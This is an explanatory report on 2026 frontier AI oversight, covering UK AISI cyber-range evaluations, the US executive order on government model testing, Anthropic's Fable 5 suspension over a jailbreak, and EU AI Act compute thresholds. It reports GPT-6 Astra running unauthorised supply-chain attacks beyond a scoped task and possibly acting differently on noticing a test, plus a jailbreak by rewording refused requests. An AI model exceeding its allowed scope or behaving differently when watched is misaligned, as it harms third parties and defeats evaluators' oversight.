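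AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on this range before Anthropic announced the model in April 2026. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also reports a 73% success rate on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial system.

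In May AISI reported on a later version of the same model. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, the difference between three successes and six could be partly due to chance, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before, which also suggests a real improvement. Pre-release test results can therefore go out of date even if the developer doesn't launch a new model.

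Neither range had human defenders, and neither penalized a model for actions that would have set off an alarm in a real company. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. AISI could not say how the model would do against well-defended networks.

AISI spent five months building a harder range, "Zero Energy", with help from the American security firm SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design. The network had stronger protections than the earlier ranges, and its builders did not plant a route for the attacker to find. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

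On 1 December, AISI announced that two models had solved its hardened cyber range (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, after an unrelated technical fault cut off a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

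The perfect scores came under conditions that favoured the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards, and the range had automated protection but no security team to respond. A mistake in the set-up also let the models reach internal systems without having to break in first, although they still had no passwords. The test is good evidence of what these models can do once they are inside a network, but weaker evidence that they could get in. The NCSC warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but still told British organisations to review any cyber risk assessment from 2025 or earlier.

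As well as examining GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, AISI tested whether the model would stay within its instructions. It ran this test before the model's release and published the results on 28 September. The testers gave the model a simulated security task with a limited scope and switched off its cyber classifiers. The model completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

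It is debatable how far the model was disobeying, because it often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. But even after AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, the model occasionally carried out complete attacks. AISI's main reservation is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. OpenAI's normal safeguards are meant to block such attacks. AISI published its findings more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model to customers.

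### What CAISI keeps to itself

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. It has published few of its evaluations. Two of the published ones cover Chinese models. One examined DeepSeek, and the other, a joint assessment with AISI in July 2026, found that Kimi K3 was behind the leading American models in cyber capability. These reports show the public how far China has progressed, but they don't cover the risks of the American models that CAISI tests by agreement.

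CAISI then stopped releasing its reports on how safely AI systems were performing, and in August members of Congress began asking why, according to the Associated Press. The White House has also kept private the voluntary testing framework it completed that month, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The American institute still issues guidance. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the institute, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA produced ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in AI training and testing, based partly on the institute's own tests of frontier models. The institute also asked for public comments on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published on 24 November.

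Such guidance explains how to run a test but doesn't give the results for a particular model. The lack of results matters more now that the White House has asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices, according to two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press. Some critics fear that officials could tone down findings to please the technology industry, while supporters hope the arrangement will bring the institute more influence and money. Outsiders cannot check whether the critics are right as long as the reports stay unpublished.

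## How voluntary is government review in practice?

Developers may legally refuse government testing in both the US and the UK. In 2026, however, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models it had just released, asked OpenAI to restrict a launch, and reportedly asked both companies to keep new models from the British testers. Both companies objected to the restrictions on their own launches but complied.

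### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Section 3 of President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 gave several agencies 60 days to create a secret test of AI models' cyber abilities and a voluntary procedure for giving the government early access to models that reach a certain level.

The test is a "classified benchmarking process" that the agencies use to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director, who co-ordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House, and the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA. The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

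A developer that takes part in the voluntary procedure can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", under rules that protect confidentiality and intellectual property;
- work with the government to choose those partners, who receive the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, among other purposes.

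Developers of models with strong cyber abilities now often supply them first to a few chosen organisations, and the order's wording suggests that the 30 days of government access come before that step. News reports often describe this as access before public release, as Forlini (2026) does in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Thirty days is a maximum, so a much shorter review would also fit the order. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, and an early unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory.

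Some officials had publicly compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines before companies can sell them. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* points out that both the May draft and the final order ruled this out. However, the clause against mandatory licensing covers only what "this section" authorises. Section 5 preserves every power that agencies already hold under other laws, and it states that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government. A company that thought officials were in effect running a licensing scheme would have to base its lawsuit on some other law.

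Developers can refuse to hand over a model, but they cannot opt out of having it labeled under the order. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, made this point in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), saying that the NSA decides by a classified benchmark "you can't see or contest". *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray, adds that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the threshold. It also warns that foreign developers could face objections at home if they submitted models to an American intelligence agency. The order attaches no duty or penalty to the label, so the label's practical effect depends on how officials use it.

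### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government made its first big intervention ten days after the order, using a different power. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on Tuesday 9 June. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyber attacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that use the model to defend computer systems.

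In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reports that the US government, AISI, private testers and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and that none of them found a universal jailbreak.

On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a directive under export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to technology. Anthropic said the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the US. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that it also shut out cyber defenders in partner countries. The order took effect at once, and the company had no reliable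 way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government gave a broad reason for the directive, citing "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to US national security, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence institute RUSI. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company traced the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round some of Fable's safeguards.

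Anthropic objected that the finding was too minor to justify a recall. In a statement on 12 June, it described a narrow technique that had exposed a few simple software flaws, all previously known. The company argued that other public models could find the same flaws without anyone bypassing a safeguard. It believed that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt" new releases across the industry.

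Eighteen days later, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the first statement had not mentioned. Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and reported that all of them could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the technique gave an attacker nothing new. It still got past a safeguard that Anthropic had meant to hold. However, the company had deliberately set its filters to block many harmless requests too, and it classed this request as one of those.

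One outside expert has supported part of this account. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's reward scheme for people who report software flaws, read the research paper and described it in comments reported in iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. She said the researchers had used published code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. When Fable refused a direct request to look for security problems, they reworded it. Moussouris called the directive "misguided" and signed a letter asking the government to lift it. But Anthropic chose her and showed her the paper privately, and she believed she was the only outsider to have read it. The comparison with other models rests only on Anthropic's tests, and outsiders cannot tell whether the government had further evidence.

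Anthropic and the government spent the next two weeks negotiating. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed the company to restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, citing "significant progress" in a letter described in *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier to catch the technique in the Amazon report. The company says that the classifier stops the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. It also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic reported their view of the old safeguards correctly, the recall is harder to explain on technical grounds.

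The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Lutnick confirmed this publicly (Bove, 2026) and wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic restored Fable to users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension.

### What Anthropic promised afterwards

The department dropped its restrictions after Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic published four commitments on the day the controls ended, and described them as a mixture of existing practice and new proposals:

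- *Access before release.* The company will give designated government partners expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. The partners can test both the models' capabilities and their safeguards before broad release, with Anthropic's technical staff alongside them.
- *Information about misuse.* Anthropic will notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, let it test the new safeguards, and send it reports on threats before publication. The company will also join the clearinghouse for software flaws that the June order created.
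- *Joint research.* Anthropic will set up teams to work on priorities it shares with the government, and will supply computing power for government tests.
- *A common standard.* It will work with the government and other developers towards a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

The published text sets no minimum period for the government's tests and does not commit Anthropic to wait for approval. Anthropic does promise more than the order required, including staff and computing power. It agreed to these commitments while the government still controlled whether the company could sell its best models.

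The company also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners on a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the technique would score low on the first criterion. With an agreed scale, developers could know in advance which findings might lead to a recall. But the companies drafting this one have an interest in which jailbreaks it rates as severe, and the government has no obligation to use it.

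According to Anthropic, government testers had examined Fable before its launch, but this did not protect the company when another company's researchers found a weakness within three days of release. A developer might still prefer to be tested, because a flaw found before launch is cheaper to fix, but it cannot treat a completed review as permission to stay on the market. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* concludes that the government can suspend a flagship product with little warning, under criteria the public has never seen. Anthropic did not dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, and asked for a law setting out how.

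### The request to hold back GPT-5.6

While Fable was still offline, OpenAI received a request from two White House offices, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director. They wanted the company to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a few partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which cited one unnamed source, called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

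OpenAI confirmed the limited release on 26 June. The company did not want this kind of control over access to become "the long-term default" (quoted in RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026), but saw compliance as the best route to a wider release. In a briefing that day, its executives pointed out that the voluntary framework promised in the order did not exist yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, a news article reposted by the University of Georgia. The general release followed on 9 July.

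Anthropic received a legal order from the Commerce Department, whereas OpenAI received a request from the White House. CNN (2026) found AI companies confused about which agency was in charge. Brad Carson, who runs a political committee that campaigns for AI safety, told CNN that recalling dangerous models was legitimate but that the current approach was "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless". Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that David Sacks, until recently Trump's AI adviser, warned by contrast that restricting access to the best American models endangered the president's strategy of winning a global race through innovation.

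The government's role grew again in July. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen which organisations could use their most capable cyber models. Those lists would now need explicit government approval, according to a CNBC report relayed in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The order had described only developers collaborating with the government to select partners. A White House official denied to CNBC that the government approves releases and called the companies' participation "voluntary". Both accounts can be true in a narrow sense, because approving a list of customers differs from approving a release, but the difference is small when only listed customers may use the model.

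### A framework that outsiders cannot read

A White House official told Semafor that the agencies had finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). On 4 August, officials went through it with developers in Washington. Forlini lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies among those present.

The White House decided not to publish its AI framework. Three people told Axios that only participating companies will get the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The Next Web reported that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not, so secrecy law alone does not explain the decision. Semafor expected the framework to mirror the evaluations already under way. On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as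 unknown which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Without such details, outsiders cannot tell how many models have gone through it or what happened to them.

The secrecy also affects competition. A company outside the process has to decide whether to join without knowing the rules, while its larger rivals have already discussed them with officials. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that smaller developers have complained about this. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bill that would create a federal framework for frontier AI, wants a civilian agency to do the work "where it can be seen and questioned".

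Keeping the test questions secret is easier to defend, because a developer that knew them could train its model to do well or badly on them. But the government could still publish the threshold. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points to older export controls as a model. For decades the government published limits on features such as encryption key length and computer performance, so that companies could work out their obligations, but kept its assessment methods classified. A published list of the cyber abilities that trigger a review could let AI developers do the same.

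### Is the order compulsory approval in disguise?

*What Should Be Done* (2026), a post dated 26 June from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, makes the most direct criticism. Its author had argued in early June that the order created a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", and the post treats the recall of Fable and the restrictions on GPT-5.6 as proof. The Center for American Progress, on the other side of American politics, reaches a similar conclusion in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which calls the August framework "voluntary" in name only.

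Others read the order as a limit on the government. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a permit system without a statute. The order cites none for that purpose, and the journal expected courts to stop any attempt quickly. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, agrees that the licensing clause rules out an FDA for AI, but adds that the order supplies the government test a workable mandatory system would need to identify models that have crossed a dangerous threshold. A later administration or Congress could attach obligations to that test.

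The events of June show that the government can keep a model off the market, but they are weaker evidence that the order gave it this power. The Commerce Department used export controls, which predated the order and did not depend on it, and the framework was still unfinished when officials approached OpenAI. Fable's suspension was a recall, since Anthropic had already released the model without needing anyone's consent. The handling of GPT-5.6 was much closer to prior approval, because officials intervened before the launch and vetted the first users, and the general release came later.

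The legal argument is also incomplete, because courts can stop an unlawful permit system only if somebody sues. Anthropic complied with a directive it considered unjustified, and OpenAI accepted a request it disliked. A lawsuit would have taken time that neither company wanted to lose, and a request may leave no formal decision to challenge. De Mooy suspects the companies judged that resisting would be worse for them than complying.

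They had reason to, since the government has means of pressure beyond export controls. Earlier in 2026 the Department of Defense had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued, and the case was still open when Trump signed the order. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register, according to Tom's Hardware, that officials given a say in early access could use that power against companies in conflict with the administration.

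The order is therefore voluntary in law, but the wider system around it is much less so. A clear test would be for a developer to decline the review and release a covered model anyway. Allowing the release would support the government's description of the review as voluntary, while responding with export controls would prove the critics right. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI tested this in June.

### How the British testers lost access

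AISI depends on developers' consent, and events in 2026 showed that it also depends on the US government's. As worded, the June directive already covered AISI's British staff, who are foreign nationals. The episode unsettled other countries' institutes too. The head of South Korea's AI Safety Institute said that delegates at a meeting in Seoul had asked for earlier information from the US before it took similar action (Yoo, 2026, *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*).

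On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to AISI. This was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The Financial Times first reported the story, and The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* noted that Anthropic had not publicly explained its decision.

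AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". By this account, AISI had not been singled out, and it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. He argued that AISI's relationships still let it examine the models that mark big advances across the industry.

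Later that month Politico reported a wider cause. The Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems first and called this "our policy with every new frontier model", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Politico's other source was a person with knowledge of the matter, according to *ΗΠΑ* on the Greek news site Enikos. A British official separately confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose article Business Standard ran as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

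The official's description is hard to reconcile with AISI's early tests of Astra. Either the US had already finished its own review of that model, or the policy was less uniform than the official claimed. The reported request was about the order of testing and did not permanently ban AISI. But if American testers use most of the time before a launch, AISI may get the model too late to influence it.

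The British government did not publicly confirm or deny the request, saying only that AISI "continues to work closely" with the US government and with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. By 12 October the White House had reversed course after lobbying by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to a Telegraph report relayed in LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

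That day Narayan announced that AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". The government did not name all the models, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, and Argon comes from Google, which was not one of the two companies in the reported request. So the announcement does not show whether AISI has received Mythos 5.1 or the other models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in September. Ministers have never confirmed that AISI lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1.

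Narayan was confident that AISI would be able to test the newest models, but did not present the arrangement as secure. He said that a country that relies on another's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". In his speech at Imperial College London the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he promised that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". A British law could require companies that sell models in the UK to submit them to AISI, but it could not stop the US government from forbidding an American company to send a model abroad. A company subject to both orders might have to keep that model out of Britain.

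## Which models does the EU AI Act cover, and when must the Commission be told?

The EU AI Act requires a company that intends to put a powerful model on the EU market to tell the European Commission, often before it has finished training the model. The amount of compute used in training, which the company calculates itself, normally triggers this duty.

### Two tiers of model

Article 3 of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model (GPAI model) as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and can be built into many different products. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. It sets no numerical threshold, but under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as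 general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

That figure is only an indication. A model trained with 10^24 operations solely to transcribe speech falls outside the Act's definition because it does one narrow job, and so does a model that only plays chess. A model below the figure can still count if it is unusually versatile. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind companies and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

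The upper tier consists of GPAI models with systemic risk. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from others with an equivalent impact. The Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, mention cyberattacks, help with chemical and biological weapons, models that copy themselves, loss of human control, discrimination and disinformation. This list is much broader than that of the American order of June 2026, which focuses on cyber risks.

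Article 51, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, places a model in this tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a GPAI model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the lower threshold. All GPAI providers have documentation and copyright duties, and providers of models in this tier must also assess and reduce risks.

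### Estimating training compute

For most large language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, counting repeats. The 6 reflects roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how the parameters should change.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens would take 6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.67 × 10^13) = 1.002 × 10^25 floating-point operations, just over the threshold. With 16 trillion tokens, the same model would take 9.6 × 10^24 and stay under it.

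A model's tier therefore doesn't depend on its size alone. In one of the European Commission's examples, a model with 600 million parameters exceeds the 10^23 threshold because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. Another model has 3.8 billion parameters but falls below the threshold because it was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens.

A provider can also estimate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission's example for Nvidia's H100 chip assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation. At that rate, 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 operations in a little over three weeks.

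Providers may estimate training compute by any method they judge accurate to within 30%. A company that carefully estimates 8 × 10^24 floating-point operations may therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the 10^25 threshold.

Providers must generally include in the total all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities before deployment, including fine-tuning as well as the main training run. They must also count the compute used to generate synthetic training data that isn't publicly accessible, including any they discard. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. If it merges several models into one, it adds up the compute used for each.

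The Commission lets providers leave out:

- tests of the model, such as evaluations and red-teaming;
- research that helped only by teaching the staff something, including failed experiments;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the "reward models" that score another model's answers during training;
- the training of a "parent" model in distillation, a technique in which a new model learns to imitate an existing one.

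The last exclusion could matter a good deal, because a company can use a lot of compute to train one large model and then distil much of its ability into a smaller one. The smaller model's official total will then omit most of the compute that made it capable.

### Who counts as the provider

The provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever it is based. Offering the model through an API, a download or a chatbot counts as placing it on the market. According to the European Commission, using it internally also counts if the work is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. A developer outside the EU can avoid being the provider by clearly excluding the EU market. If a customer then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, the customer becomes the provider.

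In principle, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of the new version if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rule of thumb is that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the 100-billion-parameter model above, that would be about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. If the company can neither find out nor estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations if the original was a systemic-risk model, and otherwise a third of 10^23.

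Anyone who modifies a systemic-risk model beyond the threshold must meet all the obligations for such models, including notifying the Commission. For other models modified beyond the threshold, the modifier's obligations cover only the modification. The Commission concedes that few modifications are currently this large.

Someone could remove a model's safeguards using far less computation than the one-third threshold, and this might greatly increase the risk. The one-third rule would not cover that change, but the underlying test of a significant change in systemic risk could.

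### Notifying the Commission

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold or of it becoming known that the model will meet it. Providers usually know in advance. They reserve computing capacity long before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before they start. If a company plans a run of 3 × 10^25 operations and settles the plan on 1 March, its notice is due by 15 March, even if training lasts into the summer. A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep monitoring its use of compute throughout the model's life and notify the Commission if the total is going to exceed the threshold.

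The notice can be short, but it must give the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explain how the provider estimated it, including any approximations. It need not contain test results, so the Commission learns early that a large model is coming but may not yet learn anything about whether it is dangerous.

The provider can argue in the same notice that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk. The provider must supply evidence, such as benchmark results or, for an unfinished model, forecasts of them. The Commission strongly advises adding details of the model's design, training data and expected use of tools. The provider cannot cite safeguards as an argument, because a model that needs them still poses the risk they are meant to reduce.

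The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, and also considers how far its compute exceeds the 10^25 threshold. The standard for "high-impact" therefore rises as the leading models improve. Because the threshold stays fixed, a new model just above it has a better case for exemption than it would have had earlier.

The provider's duties still apply while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission intends to reject it, the provider can see a draft of the decision and respond. If the Commission accepts it, the provider leaves the upper tier as soon as it is informed, but must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

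### Designation and the public list

The Commission can also put a model in the upper tier even if the provider has not notified it. It may do so when a provider has failed to report a model that meets the conditions. The duties then apply from the moment the model met the conditions, and the provider risks a fine. The Commission may also use the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act to designate a model that is equivalent to the most advanced ones in capabilities or impact. Examples of these criteria in the recitals include the quality or size of the training data, the number of users, and the model's autonomy and access to tools. The Commission says autonomy or tool use can be decisive for the models behind AI agents.

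The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who support the AI Office. The provider must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission upholds the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again.

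Article 52 also obliges the Commission to publish and update a list of GPAI models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. The European Commission's *Article 52* page, which reproduces the text in force in July 2026, gives no deadline for the first list, and it is unclear whether one has appeared. Without an official list, outsiders have to rely on estimates of compute. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, an article in the German trade press, cites an estimate by the Austrian regulator RTR that puts Meta's Llama 3 405B at about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. It also notes that the developers of most proprietary models have not published such figures.

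### Open models and older models

Providers of open models in the lower tier do not have to prepare technical documentation for authorities or information for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. All of them must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

To qualify, a provider must publish the model's weights, architecture and instructions for use, and let anyone use, change and redistribute the model free of charge. The European Commission accepts proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses, but not licences that allow only research use or require a separate licence above a certain number of users.

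This relief does not apply to models with systemic risk. The recitals treat early notice as especially important for open models because a developer cannot recall copies of a model's weights after releasing them.

Under Article 111, providers that placed a general-purpose AI model on the market before 2 August 2025 have extra time, until 2 August 2027, to comply. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in 2026, delayed many rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change the timetable for general-purpose models. Providers of older models need not retrain them if doing so is impossible for past actions, or if retrieving information about the training data would be a disproportionate burden, but they must disclose and justify any such case.

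The Commission regards everything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model, even after release, and applies the 2027 transition deadline to the model's whole life. On that reading, an improved version released in 2026 could still qualify for the 2027 deadline if it was developed from a model already on the market before August 2025, but a model from a new pre-training run could not. Providers that were already training or planning a systemic-risk model on 2 August 2025 for later release had two weeks from that date to notify the Commission.

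### Is compute the right trigger?

The main argument for using compute is that the figure is available early. It also combines the size of the model with the amount of data, and a company can calculate it without agreeing with the regulator on which tests matter. The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability but considers it the most suitable approach for now.

The compute threshold's main weakness is that developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same number of operations. A newer model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations could outperform an older one trained with 2 × 10^25, yet only the older one would meet the threshold. Distillation makes training compute an even less reliable measure of capability.

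The total also excludes computation during use. Letting a model work for longer can improve its results, as in AISI's simulated cyberattacks, but does not change its training compute.

Under the Act, a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations still counts as a systemic-risk model if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. But the Commission's guidelines currently require notification only when a model crosses the compute threshold or when a systemic-risk model undergoes a large enough modification. A provider could therefore have all the other duties that come with a systemic-risk model without having to notify the Commission. The Commission can designate such a model, but only after finding out about it some other way.

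Governments have mostly complained that the threshold covers too many models, rather than too few. France and Germany pressed for a higher one to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), a report for the regulatory news service MLex. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision and a rebuttal mechanism. By April 2026, tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 within months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

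The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the whole law. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. In May the Commission still described the threshold as "under review", and no change is known to have followed.

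Raising the threshold to 10^26, the figure used in several American state laws, would exempt companies whose models are large but no longer near the frontier. It would also exempt more of the efficient models that a compute threshold already misses, unless the Commission added tests of capability. The Act allows the Commission to add such tests, but the same internal note listed the criteria for systemic risk among the items to "de-prioritise".

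## What must a provider evaluate before placing a model on the EU market?

Before a company places a general-purpose model with systemic risk on the EU market, it must test what the model can do, try to break its safeguards and reduce the risks it finds. The AI Act states these duties in a few lines, and most of the leading American and European developers have signed a Code of Practice that gives a detailed procedure for meeting them. Each company carries out the procedure itself, normally with an outside evaluator, and reports the results to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers. The company does not need the office's approval to release the model.

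### The duties in the Act

Article 53 applies to every GPAI provider and deals mainly with documentation. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, providers must keep up-to-date technical documentation, including test results, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. They must also explain the model's capabilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers in the lower tier must therefore document their tests, but Article 53 does not specify which dangers to test for.

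Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk:

- *Evaluation.* They must test the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. This includes adversarial testing, or red-teaming.
- *Risk assessment and mitigation.* They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. The wording in RGPD's *Article 55*, an online copy of the provision, covers risks from developing and using a model as well as from placing it on the market.
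- *Incident reporting.* They must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
- *Cybersecurity.* They must adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure.

Article 55 does not list the tests that count as state of the art or set an acceptable level of risk. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, supplies much of the missing detail. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all GPAI providers, while the third chapter, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), is only for providers of models with systemic risk. Companies can use the Code to demonstrate compliance with the Act, but the third chapter states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

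### The framework and the four named risks

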